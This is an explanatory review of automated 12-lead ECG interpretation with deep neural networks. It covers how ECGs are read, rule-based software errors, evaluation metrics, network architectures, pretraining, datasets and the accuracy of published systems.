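# Automated 12-lead ECG interpretation with deep learning: accuracy, reliability and the evidence needed for clinical use

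## What is a 12-lead ECG, and how is it read today?

A 12-lead electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording, usually ten seconds long, of the heart's electrical activity seen from twelve directions. Doctors order it more often than any other heart test. It is quick, cheap and painless, and it helps them recognise rhythm disturbances, problems with electrical conduction in the heart, and heart attacks. Computers have helped interpret ECGs since about 1960, and most ECG machines now print a suggested interpretation with the tracing. The conventional programs that produce these interpretations measure the waves and apply written criteria. Deep neural networks instead learn from very large collections of recordings already labelled with diagnoses, and one system can report on dozens of findings at once. Their clinical value depends on how accurate they are, whether they remain accurate across different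 hospitals, machines and patients, and what doctors do with the results.

### Electrodes, leads and waves

A nurse or technician sticks ten electrodes to the skin, six across the chest and one on each limb. Each lead is a recording of the voltage difference between two places, or between one place and the average of several. *Recommendations for the standardization and interpretation of the electrocardiogram* (Kligfield, Gettes and colleagues, 2007), a statement by the main US cardiology societies, describes the classical model, which represents the heart's electrical activity at any instant as an arrow with a direction and a length. The voltage in a lead is the projection of that arrow onto the lead's direction, multiplied by the lead's strength. Activity that runs along a lead therefore gives a tall deflection, and activity that runs across it gives almost none. A lead's strength depends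 on the shape of the chest and the tissues in it, so two people with identical hearts can have different tracings.

Ten electrodes give twelve leads by a little arithmetic, which Alexandrov, Dumitrescu and colleagues, in *Channel Efficiency in ECG-Based Multi-label Cardiac Diagnosis*, lay out. The electrode on the right leg serves as electrical ground. The other nine yield eight recorded signals: the chest leads V1 to V6, lead I (left arm minus right arm) and lead II (left leg minus right arm). The machine calculates the remaining four from leads I and II:

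- III = II − I
- aVR = −(I + II) / 2
- aVL = I − II / 2
- aVF = II − I / 2

Four of the twelve leads are calculated from other leads and add no new information, but doctors keep them because some patterns are easier to spot from a particular angle. At a common sampling rate of 500 readings per second per lead, a ten-second recording of all twelve leads contains 60,000 numbers.

Each normal heartbeat produces the same sequence of marks on the tracing. The P wave, a low bump, appears as the two upper chambers (the atria) activate. The impulse then passes through the atrioventricular (AV) node, which delays it before the two lower chambers (the ventricles) activate. Their activation produces the QRS complex, which is tall and narrow and normally lasts 80 to 100 milliseconds in adults. The PR interval is the time from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex. After the QRS complex,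 the tracing should be almost level during the ST segment, when the ventricles have activated but not yet begun to recover. The T wave marks their recovery. Two other important measurements are the QT interval, from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, and the RR interval, from one beat to the next, which gives the heart rate and its regularity.

### What a reader looks for

Most ECG findings fall into a few groups. Rhythm findings concern where the heartbeat starts and how regular it is. In atrial fibrillation, the most common sustained rhythm disorder, the atria quiver, so the P waves disappear and the RR intervals follow no pattern. Conduction findings concern the path of the electrical impulse through the heart. In left bundle branch block, the impulse takes a slow route to the left ventricle and arrives late, which widens the QRS complex beyond 120 milliseconds and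 changes its shape in most leads.

Ischaemia (heart muscle short of blood) and infarction (heart muscle dying or dead from lack of blood) form the group with the most urgent diagnoses. The best-known sign in this group is ST elevation, where the ST segment rises above the baseline in neighbouring leads, which may mean that a clot has closed a coronary artery. Chamber enlargement mainly affects the size of the waves. For example, a thickened left ventricle tends to produce taller QRS complexes. Other findings include a long QT interval, which is associated with a higher risk of dangerous rhythms, and an unusual axis (overall direction) of the QRS complex.

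Papers group ECG findings differently. *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation* (Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues, 2025) uses five groups much like these and counts premature beats as rhythm findings. *Validation of an automated artificial intelligence system for 12‑lead ECG interpretation* (Herman, Demolder and colleagues, 2023) sorts twenty findings into six groups, with separate groups for premature beats and for axis.

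One recording can carry several findings because they concern different parts of the beat. In the Brazilian guideline by Pastore, Samesima and Pereira-Filho (2016), *III SBC Guidelines on the Analysis and Issuance of Electrocardiographic Reports*, the reader checks the rhythm and rate, the P wave and PR interval, the axis, the QRS complex, and finally the ST segment, T wave and QT interval, any of which can be abnormal. A patient in atrial fibrillation may also have left bundle branch block and a long QT interval. A computer program therefore has to perform multi-label classification, giving a separate yes or no for each finding. Twenty findings allow over a million combinations, although many are rare and some are contradictory. Findings also interfere with one another. For example, left bundle branch block distorts the part of the tracing where a doctor looks for infarction.

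### The printed reading

In daily practice, the machine prints a provisional reading within seconds, and a clinician later confirms, edits or deletes it. The programs that produce these readings are mostly rule-based, and Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, still describe such software as the clinical standard. One of the most widely used programs is GE Healthcare's 12SL, on sale since 1980. Its rules are unusually easy to inspect because GE Healthcare publishes them in its *Marquette 12SL ECG Analysis Program Physician’s Guide* (2019).

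The program starts by finding the heartbeats. It removes any pacemaker spikes, filters out frequencies above and below those typical of a QRS complex, and adds up the result across all twelve leads. When the sum crosses a threshold, the program registers a beat. It then raises the threshold for 200 milliseconds so that it does not count the T wave as another beat. It groups the beats by shape and picks the group that best represents normal conduction. It then builds one typical beat per lead by taking the median voltage of that group at each instant. Interference distorts the median less than the mean. For voltages of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 100, for example, the median is 10 and the mean is 26. Finally, the program marks where each wave starts and ends on this composite beat, and measures heights and intervals.

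The program then applies its diagnostic criteria. Some are simple. If the rhythm is normal in origin and an adult's PR interval is 210 milliseconds or longer, the program prints "with 1st degree AV block", meaning that the electrical signal passes slowly from the atria to the ventricles. The rule for atrial fibrillation has more steps. The program first tests for a paced rhythm, atrial flutter and three kinds of rhythm with a regular origin. If none of these fits, it reports atrial fibrillation if either the RR intervals vary by more than 15% of their average, with no organised pattern and no regular atrial activity, or the atrial rate is above 400 per minute. Besides these rules, the product has an optional tool for suspected heart attacks that uses a neural network.

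This kind of step-by-step analysis depends on accurate early measurements. The P wave is the most error-prone because it is small and sometimes nearly flat. In *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*, a Japanese task force report, Katoh, Yashima and colleagues (2021) identify poor P-wave recognition as a primary cause of wrong readings. They describe a 71-year-old man with clear atrial fibrillation. The software reported first-degree AV block with a slightly irregular normal rhythm, and his follow-up was set for a year later. It had probably missed both the quivering baseline and the irregular beats, but the task force could only infer the cause because Japanese manufacturers do not publish their full rules.

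The error rate of such software depends heavily on the patients and on what counts as an error. Katoh and colleagues found inappropriate readings in 2.2% of 50,000 consecutive recordings from health check-ups, most often a false report of infarction. Kraik and colleagues tested one machine on 526 adults with heart complaints and judged about 39% of the readings wrong. The machine missed ischaemia in 43 cases and falsely reported it in 31. The two error rates differ partly because most people at a check-up have a normal tracing, which software is less likely to misread.

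*Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (Chiu, Sahashi and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent study, compared 159,630 readings by 12SL at a Los Angeles hospital with the versions that doctors signed. Doctors had changed 31.3% of them. The share fell unevenly from 42.2% in 2011–12 to 18.4% in 2023 as newer versions of the program were introduced, but the doctors doing the reading may also have changed. These percentages could be higher or lower than the program's error rate, because any difference in wording counted as a change, while wrong readings that doctors accepted were not counted.

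Among the reports they edited, doctors deleted "anterior infarct" from 44.6% of those that contained it, "inferior infarct" from 32.0%, and statements about pacemakers from 58.2%. They most often added "prolonged QT interval". These percentages leave out reports that doctors signed unchanged, so the share of all infarct statements that doctors reject must be lower. The pattern still agrees with the Japanese one, in which false infarction was the most common error. Chiu and colleagues also cite evidence that reports from deep networks need fewer major edits.

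### How to score a reading

Researchers score such a system by comparing its output with a reference standard, the diagnosis they treat as correct. For most ECG findings, this is the opinion of one or more experts, who do not always agree. The comparison gives four counts per finding. Suppose a program checks 1,000 recordings for two findings. Atrial fibrillation is present in 100 of them, and second-degree AV block, in which some atrial beats fail to reach the ventricles, is present in 10.

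| Finding | Present, flagged | Present, missed | Absent, flagged | Absent, not flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Atrial fibrillation | 90 | 10 | 30 | 870 |
| Second-degree AV block | 5 | 5 | 15 | 975 |
| Both, pooled | 95 | 15 | 45 | 1,845 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the finding whom the program flags, which for atrial fibrillation is 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the finding whom the program does not flag, 870 of 900, or 96.7%. Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, 90 of 120, or 75%. For second-degree AV block, sensitivity is 50%, specificity is 98.5% and positive predictive value is 25%. Although specificity is higher than for atrial fibrillation, three in four flags are false because so few of the recordings contain AV block. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is of little help here because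 a program that never flagged AV block would score 99%, higher than this program's 98%.

The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value in their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value / (sensitivity + positive predictive value)

The F1 score is 0.82 for atrial fibrillation and 0.33 for AV block. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a program cannot get a good F1 by flagging everyone. It ignores the 870 people whom the program correctly did not flag. Engineers often report F1, but statisticians tend to dislike it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) assessed 32 measures against two requirements. The first was that a model with the correct probabilities should get the best expected score.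 The second was that a measure should either describe statistical performance alone or properly weigh the harms of false positives and false negatives. F1 was the only measure that met neither requirement.

All these figures depend on a threshold. A network gives each finding a score, usually between 0 and 1, and reports the finding when the score exceeds the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Two other measures summarise performance across all thresholds. One is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive recording scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The atrial fibrillation example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs, and AUROC is the share that the program ranks correctly. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only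 on the order of the scores, so dividing every score by 100 would leave it unchanged, even though the scores would then be useless as probabilities.

AUPRC is the area under the curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity. Its level depends on how common the finding is. In the example, random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.10 for atrial fibrillation and about 0.01 for AV block, so an AUPRC of 0.40 is about four times the random level for atrial fibrillation and about 40 times the random level for AV block. Some researchers prefer AUPRC for rare findings because they think AUROC makes a system look better than it is. Van Calster and colleagues reject this argument because, in their view, the two measure different things and AUPRC leaves out true negatives, which matter in medicine. A doctor cannot tell from either number how many flags will be false at the threshold in use.

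When there are many findings, authors usually also report an average, calculated in one of two ways. A macro average is the mean of the scores for each finding, so a rare finding counts as much as a common one. A pooled (or micro) average is calculated from the total counts across all findings, as in the last row of the table, so common findings dominate. In the example, the same program has a macro F1 of 0.58 and a pooled F1 of 0.76 on the same recordings. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the pooled score is 80% even though the model detects one class only half the time, and recommends also publishing the results for each class.

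### Visible findings and hidden conditions

Researchers have also trained networks to estimate conditions that, unlike the findings described so far, no expert can read from the tracing. The standard example is low ejection fraction, in which the left ventricle expels too small a share of its blood with each beat. Doctors normally measure ejection fraction with ultrasound. A network trained on ECGs paired with ultrasound results can estimate from a new ECG alone how likely it is that a patient's ejection fraction is low.

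The same disease can appear in both tasks. For example, recognising atrial fibrillation while it is happening is ordinary ECG reading, but estimating from a normal-looking tracing whether the patient has it at other times is detecting hidden disease.

The two tasks need different reference standards and allow different checks, so high accuracy at one is not evidence of accuracy at the other. A cardiologist who doubts a report of atrial fibrillation can look at the tracing and overrule the report, but has to order an ultrasound scan to check a report of low ejection fraction.

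Some diagnoses depend only partly on the ECG. An ECG can show signs of a thick left ventricle, but ultrasound measures the thickness itself. An ECG can also miss a heart attack. GE Healthcare cites a study of 391,208 patients with acute infarction, of whom 30,759 (about 8%) had a normal first ECG. A program that calls those ECGs normal is right if the reference standard is an expert's reading, but wrong if it is the patient's final diagnosis.

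## How does a deep network turn a recording into a list of findings?

A deep network passes the recorded voltages through many layers of simple arithmetic to produce one score for each finding. Unlike rule-based software, it does this without first measuring the waves or being given a definition of a P wave. The numbers used in the arithmetic, called weights, start random, and training adjusts them until the scores agree with the labels on a large collection of past recordings. Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) call this end-to-end learning in *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*. They trained their network on more than two million Brazilian recordings to detect six abnormalities, and several later systems reuse its design.

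### Preparing the recording

The input is a table of numbers with one row per lead and one column per instant. Ten seconds at 500 readings per second gives 12 rows and 5,000 columns. Most networks need every table to have the same shape, but ECG machines use different sampling rates and recordings vary in length. Developers therefore resample each recording, which means estimating the voltage at new, evenly spaced instants. They also pad short recordings with zeros and cut long ones. The Ribeiro network takes 4,096 columns at 400 readings per second, according to *Screening for Chagas disease from the electrocardiogram using a deep neural network*. That is 10.24 seconds, so a seven-second recording needs more than three seconds of zeros.

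Filtering usually comes next. *An Electrocardiogram Foundation Model Built on over 10 Million Recordings* (Li, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical sequence for its network, ECGFounder. A filter at 0.5 Hz removes slow baseline drift, a second at 50 Hz removes fast noise, and a third removes mains interference.

A network may not need this cleaning. Salimi, Kalmady and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Best Practices for ECG Pre-Processing in Machine Learning*, tested the usual steps with three kinds of network on three datasets. Filtering made no measurable difference, although this does not show whether it would affect results on recordings from other hospitals. Lowering the sampling rate reduced computation but did not raise accuracy. Mehari and Strodthoff (2023), in *Towards quantitative precision for ECG analysis*, found no significant difference between 100 and 500 readings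 per second, but note that their test set could have missed a benefit for rare findings.

Scaling can remove information that a doctor would use. Many developers subtract the mean from each reading and divide by the standard deviation, a step called z-scoring. If they do this lead by lead, a tracing with QRS complexes 3 millivolts tall can come out identical to one with complexes of 1 millivolt. *HeartBeatAI* (2026) presents this as an advantage because the network can then rely on shape and rhythm across different clinical settings. *MS-ECG-FM* (Lewis, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the voltages unscaled because doctors recognise a thickened left ventricle by adding wave heights in certain leads and comparing the sum with a fixed limit, a comparison that makes no sense after z-scoring.

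Most developers feed in all twelve leads, but Alexandrov and colleagues got better results when they left out the four calculated leads and used only the eight recorded signals. Information from outside the tracing can also help. When Mehari and Strodthoff added age, sex, height and weight through a small side network, the average score rose for every model they tried.

### Convolutions and residual connections

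Most ECG networks are built from one-dimensional convolutions. A convolution slides a filter, which is a short list of weights, along the recording one step at a time. At each step, the network multiplies the readings under the filter by the corresponding weights and adds up the products. For example, a filter with weights −1, 2, −1 gives −1 + 10 − 1 = 8 for a sharp peak with readings 1, 5, 1, but only −4 + 10 − 4 = 2 for a gentle hump with readings 4, 5, 4. The peaks are equally high, but the filter responds four times as strongly to the sharp one, so it would tend to respond much more to QRS complexes than to T waves. With twelve leads, the filter has a separate set of weights for each lead and adds all the products together. A layer contains dozens or hundreds of filters. Between layers, the network applies a non-linear step, usually replacing negative values with zero, because otherwise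 the layers together would amount to one long filter.

Later layers apply filters to the outputs of earlier ones. Most networks also shorten the signal as it passes through, so a filter of the same width covers more time in later layers. *Overcoming data scarcity in life-threatening arrhythmia detection through transfer learning* describes a single-lead network with 16 blocks of layers, whose input has 200 readings per second. Every other block halves the signal's length, so after eight halvings each position represents 256 readings, or 1.28 seconds. A filter three positions wide would cover 15 milliseconds at the start, a fraction of a QRS complex, and almost four seconds at the end, enough to compare several beats.

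Networks with many layers are hard to train. Training adjusts each weight using a correction passed backwards from the output, and every layer multiplies this correction by some factor. If twenty layers each multiply it by 0.5, about a millionth of it reaches the first layer, and the weights there barely change. A residual connection adds a block's input to its output, so the block computes x + F(x) instead of F(x). The block then multiplies the correction by 1 + F′(x), which stays close to 1 when F changes slowly. The connection also carries fine detail of the waveform forward to later layers.

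More depth does not always help. Ribeiro and colleagues got their best results with about a quarter of the layers and weights of the earlier single-lead network that inspired the 16-block design, even though they had far more data.

After the last block, the network typically averages each filter's output over time. The result is a fixed-length list of numbers, called a representation, that summarises the recording. The part of the network that produces it is called the encoder.

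### Transformers and state-space models

A convolutional network combines information from distant parts of the recording only in its late layers. A transformer, the design behind large language models, can relate any part to any other in a single layer. Lewis and colleagues cut each lead into 20 half-second pieces and turn each piece into a list of numbers called a token, which makes 240 tokens for twelve leads. They add a code for the lead and the time to each token, since a transformer has no other information about order. The network then applies an operation called attention. For each token, it calculates how relevant each of the others is, converts these scores into weights that add up to 1, and builds a new token from the weighted average. Attention is meant to capture relations across time and between leads, such as ST elevation that appears in leads II, III and aVF together.

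Attention takes a lot of computation on long recordings because it compares every pair of tokens. A 10-second recording with 240 tokens has 57,600 pairs, but a ten-minute recording has 60 times as many tokens and 3,600 times as many pairs. Some diagnoses need hours of signal, so *BenchECG and xECG* (Lunelli, Nicolson and colleagues, 2025) uses a different design.

Structured state-space models, often called S4 models, carry a running summary through the recording instead. Mehari and Strodthoff give the equations:

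x′(t) = A x(t) + B u(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + D u(t)

In these equations, u is the incoming signal, x is the summary (the state) and y is the output. Training determines the values of A, B, C and D. In the simplest case, the state is a single number, which the model multiplies by a fixed factor at each reading before adding the new voltage. With a factor of 0.9, almost nothing of a voltage remains after 100 readings, whereas 37% remains with a factor of 0.99. A real model combines many such numbers, some fading quickly and others slowly, and is meant to capture patterns that develop over a long stretch. Because the equations describe continuous time, a user can switch to another sampling rate by changing the step size. Mehari and Strodthoff trained a model at 100 readings per second and ran it at 500 with no loss of accuracy.

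Most recent large ECG models are transformers, but this may be a habit from language research. *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (Al-Masud and Strodthoff, 2026) compared the three designs under the same conditions, and the state-space model did best on most tasks, with only about 3 million weights.

### From scores to a report

The last layer converts the representation into one number per finding, z, which can be negative or positive. A sigmoid function squeezes this number into the range from 0 to 1:

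p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Each finding has its own sigmoid, so several scores can be high at once. In a network designed to give a single diagnosis, the scores would add up to 1, so a high score for atrial fibrillation would force a low score for left bundle branch block, even in a patient who has both.

To train the network, developers need a measure of how wrong the scores are. The usual choice is binary cross-entropy. The loss is −ln(p) if the finding is present and −ln(1 − p) if it is absent. Suppose a patient has atrial fibrillation and neither of two other findings:

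| Finding | Score | True label | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.9 | 1 | −ln(0.9) = 0.105 |
| Left bundle branch block | 0.2 | 0 | −ln(0.8) = 0.223 |
| Long QT interval | 0.6 | 0 | −ln(0.4) = 0.916 |

The mean loss is 0.415, and almost three quarters of the total loss comes from the long QT score. Training changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The slope of each loss with respect to z is the score minus the label, which gives −0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 here, so the long QT score gets the largest correction. Training repeats this step over the whole collection, usually many times.

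The report lists each finding whose score is above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 for everything, it would list atrial fibrillation and, wrongly, a long QT interval. Raising the long QT threshold to 0.7 would remove this error but also miss any true cases with scores between 0.5 and 0.7. Developers often set a separate threshold for each finding, using recordings kept out of training. *CODE-II* (Abreu, Paixão and colleagues, 2026) used the thresholds that gave the highest F1 scores, though the right threshold in a clinic depends on the harm done by misses and false alarms. The *CODE-II* network has 66 outputs, including "normal", which by definition excludes the other 65. Separate sigmoids do not enforce this, so without an additional rule the report could list both "normal" and atrial fibrillation.

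A network's score rises gradually around a cut-off, whereas a written rule switches at an exact value, such as 210 milliseconds in the 12SL rule for first-degree AV block. Ribeiro and colleagues found that most of their network's mistakes occurred near cut-offs, such as reporting an abnormally slow rhythm when the heart rate was slightly above 50 beats per minute.

### Rare findings and missing labels

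First-degree AV block appeared in 1.5% of the recordings that Ribeiro and colleagues collected. A network can achieve a low average loss on a finding this rare by giving every recording a low score. Class weighting counters this by multiplying the loss for positive recordings by a constant. A common choice is the ratio of negatives to positives, which would be about 64 here.

A drawback of class weighting is that the scores are no longer probabilities. If the true probability of a finding is q and positive examples are weighted by w, the score that minimises the weighted loss is wq / (wq + 1 − q). With w = 64, a patient with an average chance of AV block (q = 1.5%) would get a score of about 0.5, which looks like a 50% probability.

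Focal loss reduces the influence of easy cases, whichever label they have. It multiplies each loss by (1 − c)², where c is the score the network gave to the correct answer. The exponent can vary but is usually 2. In the example above, the three losses fall from 0.105, 0.223 and 0.916 to 0.001, 0.009 and 0.330. The first two almost disappear, so thousands of easy negatives no longer outweigh a few difficult cases.

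This emphasis on difficult cases does harm when the label is wrong. Li and colleagues took their labels from existing hospital reports, and doctors seldom list everything on a tracing, so a network that gives a high score to an unmentioned finding may be right. For unmentioned findings, Li and colleagues therefore use the penalty (1.5 − p)p², where p is the network's score. Its slope, 3p(1 − p), falls to zero as p approaches 1, so training hardly corrects a very confident score, whereas cross-entropy would correct it most strongly. Some confident false positives may also survive, and nobody can tell from the training data which ones they are.

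### Pretraining

Expert labels are scarce, but hospitals have archives of millions of ECGs. Pretraining uses an archive to train an encoder on a task whose answers the archive already contains, so developers need fewer new labels later. An ECG foundation model is a network that developers pretrain on a very large collection of ECGs and can then adapt to many tasks.

The most direct method is supervised pretraining on existing reports. Li and colleagues started from a database of 10.8 million recordings, found 287 phrases in the reports, kept 150 as labels and trained ECGFounder to predict them. Doctors had written the reports with help from the 12SL program, so the labels may reflect some of its tendencies.

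Masked reconstruction needs no reports. The developer divides a recording into patches, hides some of them and trains the network to restore the missing voltages. The loss is typically the squared difference between the restored and the true values. To restore a hidden QRS complex in lead V4, the network has to use the rhythm of the other beats and the shapes in neighbouring leads. ST-MEM, one of the models compared in *FOUND-AF* (2026), works this way. A disadvantage is that the network is also trained to restore the noise in the exact voltages. HuBERT-ECG, another model in the comparison, first sorts pieces of signal into clusters and predicts only the cluster of the hidden piece.

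Contrastive learning between signals teaches the encoder which signals belong together. In a common version, the developer makes two altered copies of a recording, perhaps by cropping it or adding noise. Training brings their representations together and pushes them away from those of other recordings. *PACE-ECG* (2026) pairs repeat recordings from the same patient. The choice of pairs matters because the encoder learns to ignore whatever differs within a pair. If a patient developed atrial fibrillation between two recordings, pairing them could teach the encoder to ignore the change a doctor is looking for.

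Contrastive predictive coding uses pairs from within a single recording. In Mehari and Strodthoff's version, the network summarises the signal up to a certain moment and learns to distinguish the true representation of the signal 120 milliseconds later from representations taken elsewhere in the same recording.

A further method matches signals with report text. Lewis and colleagues take a batch of ECGs and one report for each. Their network encodes the ECGs, and a medical language model whose weights stay fixed encodes the reports. They then calculate the similarity s between every ECG and every report. For each ECG, the loss is

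−ln( e^(s_own/τ) / Σ e^(s_j/τ) )

where s_own is the similarity to its own report, the sum covers all reports in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar pairs. Suppose an ECG has a similarity of 0.8 to its own report and of 0.2 and 0.1 to two others, and τ is 0.5. The three exponentials are 4.95, 1.49 and 1.22. Its own report has 64.6% of the total, and the loss is 0.437. Training raises this share. An ECG report mentions only what readers normally look for, so Lewis and colleagues also use reports of heart ultrasound scans, chest X-rays and hospital stays, and draw one of the available reports at random each time.

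The joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) hides part of the signal, as masked reconstruction does, but the network predicts the hidden part's representation rather than its voltages. *Learning General Representation of 12-Lead Electrocardiogram with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2024) introduced one such model, ECG-JEPA. A teacher network encodes the whole recording, and a student network encodes only the visible patches. A small third network uses the student's output to predict the teacher's output for the hidden patches, and the loss is the absolute difference between the prediction and that output. Both encoders could reduce this loss to zero by giving the same useless constant output for every patient. *Self-Supervised Pre-Training with Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture Boosts ECG Classification Performance* (2024) describes two safeguards. The loss does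 not update the teacher directly, and the teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

Al-Masud and Strodthoff also compared five pretraining methods that need no reports, using up to 11 million recordings. Contrastive predictive coding performed best, slightly ahead of JEPA. They suggest that predicting forward in time suits an ECG better than filling in arbitrary gaps. They did not test reconstruction of raw voltages or any method that uses reports.

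### Fine-tuning and frozen encoders

To adapt a pretrained network, developers discard its final layer, keep the rest (the encoder), and attach a new layer with an output for each finding they want. In full fine-tuning, they then train all the weights on the new labels. Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, let the encoder change 10 to 100 times more slowly than the new layer, which helps preserve what it has learned. Al-Masud and Strodthoff recommend continuing the pretraining on the new recordings before using the labels.

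The alternative is to freeze the encoder's weights and train only the new part, which takes much less computation. If the new part is a single linear layer, researchers call this linear probing. It shows more clearly how well pretraining worked, because fine-tuning can make up for a poor encoder. On PTB-XL, a widely used German dataset, Lunelli and colleagues found that the models' AUROCs differed by at most 0.008 after fine-tuning but by up to 0.050 with linear probing.

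Results from a linear probe need a baseline. Lewis and colleagues put a linear layer on an untrained encoder with random weights, and it reached an AUROC of 0.929 for a thickened left ventricle, against 0.953 for their pretrained model. Much of that diagnosis can be made from voltage alone. For sinus arrhythmia, where the heartbeat starts in the normal place but has an uneven rhythm, the untrained encoder reached only 0.582 and the pretrained one 0.944.

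Pretraining helps most when labels are few. In a comparison by Al-Masud and colleagues with 250 to 1,000 labelled recordings, the pretrained network ECG-JEPA needed 11% to 42% as many labels as a network trained from scratch to reach the same accuracy.

### What short windows and fewer leads can lose

Many networks receive less than the full ten-second recording. Al-Masud and colleagues usually gave their models 2.5-second segments and averaged the scores of four segments. Mehari and Strodthoff's earlier finding that accuracy peaked with inputs of two to three seconds supports this choice. Segments this short can show most findings because most affect every beat, and three seconds contain three to five beats at a normal heart rate.

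Second-degree AV block is an exception. In type I, the PR interval grows from beat to beat until one QRS complex is missing, then the cycle repeats. At 60 atrial beats per minute, a cycle of five beats takes five seconds. A 2.5-second segment may show only two or three beats with long PR intervals, which looks like first-degree block. Averaging the segment scores can then miss the second-degree block. If the one segment with the missing beat scores 0.9 and the other three score 0.1, the average is 0.3, below a threshold of 0.5.

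The result from Mehari and Strodthoff does not rule out such a loss, because it is an average over 71 findings. If the AUROC for one finding fell by 0.10, the average would fall by only 0.0014. In *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (2026), a network detected 97.4% of first-degree blocks but only 76.5% of type I second-degree blocks. This difference fits the explanation, but the network also had fewer examples of the less common blocks to learn from.

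The edges of a window cause a related problem. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) classified individual beats and did worse on abnormal beats at the start or end of a ten-second window, where the neighbouring beats are missing. Centring a new window on each of these beats solved the problem. Paper printouts usually show only 2.5 seconds of each lead, which similarly limits systems that read images of ECGs.

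Some rhythm problems cannot be captured in a ten-second recording. For example, a network cannot directly recognise an episode of atrial fibrillation that ended before the recording began. For long recordings, *Multi-Window Temporal Analysis for Enhanced Arrhythmia Classification* (2025) got the best results with windows of 10 to 20 minutes.

Removing leads reduces accuracy more for some findings than for others. When Lewis and colleagues reduced the input from twelve leads to lead I, the average AUROC fell from 0.969 to 0.936 for rhythm findings, from 0.958 to 0.878 for conduction findings and from 0.944 to 0.810 for infarction. An irregular rhythm shows in every lead, while an infarction changes mainly the leads that face the damaged area. Using three leads with different views (I, II and V2) raised the AUROC for infarction to 0.927. *Convolutional neural network (CNN)-enabled electrocardiogram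 (ECG) analysis* found lead I almost as good as twelve leads for AV block and complete bundle branch block. This is compatible with the larger drop Lewis and colleagues found for conduction, because their conduction group also includes blocks in smaller branches, which doctors recognise partly from the axis, and measuring the axis requires more than one lead. Lewis and colleagues took their single leads from hospital recordings of patients at rest, so accuracy could be lower with a wearable device on a moving person.

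## How accurate are published systems, and why are their scores hard to compare?

The best published networks are very accurate on common rhythm and conduction findings. For atrial fibrillation and left bundle branch block, they reach AUROCs of 0.96 or more, even in countries that supplied none of their training data. They do much worse on some others, including certain infarctions and abnormally small QRS complexes. An average over all findings hides these differences. Averages are also hard to compare between papers, because papers usually use different recordings and lists of findings, and sometimes different averaging methods.

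### The main datasets

Most research relies on a few large collections of recordings. The table gives rounded figures, most from comparisons by Li and colleagues and Lunelli and colleagues.

| Dataset | Country and setting | Recordings | Patients | Labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PTB-XL | Germany, clinical recordings, 1989–1996 | 21,800 | 18,900 | 71 |
| CODE | Brazil, telehealth network, 2010–2017 | 2.3 million | 1.7 million | 6 |
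| CODE-15% | Brazil, public subset of CODE | 346,000 | 234,000 | 6 |
| CODE-II | Brazil, same telehealth network | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 66 |
| MIMIC-IV-ECG | USA, one Boston hospital | 800,000 | 161,000 | no fixed list |
| Harvard-Emory | USA, teaching hospitals | 10.8 million | 1.8 million | 150 |
| Tongji | China, hospital | 180,000 | 71,000 | 21 |
| CPSC2018 | China, hospitals | 6,900 | 6,900 | 9 |

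MIMIC-IV-ECG has no fixed list of targets because researchers often take them from the linked hospital records, such as discharge diagnoses. Many comparisons include three more Chinese collections: Chapman, Ningbo and SPH. CODE has a small companion dataset, CODE-test, with 827 recordings from 2018. Two cardiologists labelled each recording and a third settled disagreements, according to *Automated Diagnostic Reports from Images of Electrocardiograms at the Point-of-Care* (Khunte, Sangha and colleagues, 2024).

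The last column counts labels, which are not the same as diseases. The 150 Harvard-Emory labels include "abnormal ECG", "borderline ECG" and phrases that compare a recording with an earlier one, such as "T wave inversion no longer evident in". A network that receives a single recording cannot detect such a change. The six CODE labels are all standard findings: atrial fibrillation, left bundle branch block, right bundle branch block, first-degree AV block, sinus bradycardia (a slow rhythm of normal origin) and sinus tachycardia (a fast one).

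### ECGFounder, finding by finding

ECGFounder, which Li and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in July 2025, covers all 150 Harvard-Emory labels. On about 835,000 recordings kept out of training, its AUROC exceeded 0.95 for 80 labels. The mean across all 150 was 0.920, so the other 70 must average less than 0.89. The lowest AUROC for a rhythm label was 0.755, for sinus pause, a gap in which the heart's natural pacemaker fails to fire on time. Only 151 test recordings had this label, and a version of the network that used lead I alone scored higher (0.844) despite having less information, so neither figure is likely to be precise.

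Li and colleagues then ran the network on PTB-XL without training it further. This is a selection from the 30 findings they report:

| Finding in PTB-XL | Recordings with it | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Atrial fibrillation | 1,514 | 0.993 | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Left bundle branch block | 539 | 0.989 | 95.9% | 96.5% |
| Premature ventricular beats | 1,146 | 0.987 | 96.5% | 95.9% |
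| Anteroseptal infarct | 2,415 | 0.945 | 89.1% | 88.2% |
| First-degree AV block | 802 | 0.911 | 66.1% | 92.1% |
| Thickened left ventricle | 2,419 | 0.900 | 86.0% | 78.8% |
| Normal ECG | 9,857 | 0.887 | 95.2% | 63.9% |
| Inferior infarct | 2,726 | 0.851 | 82.5% | 73.2% |
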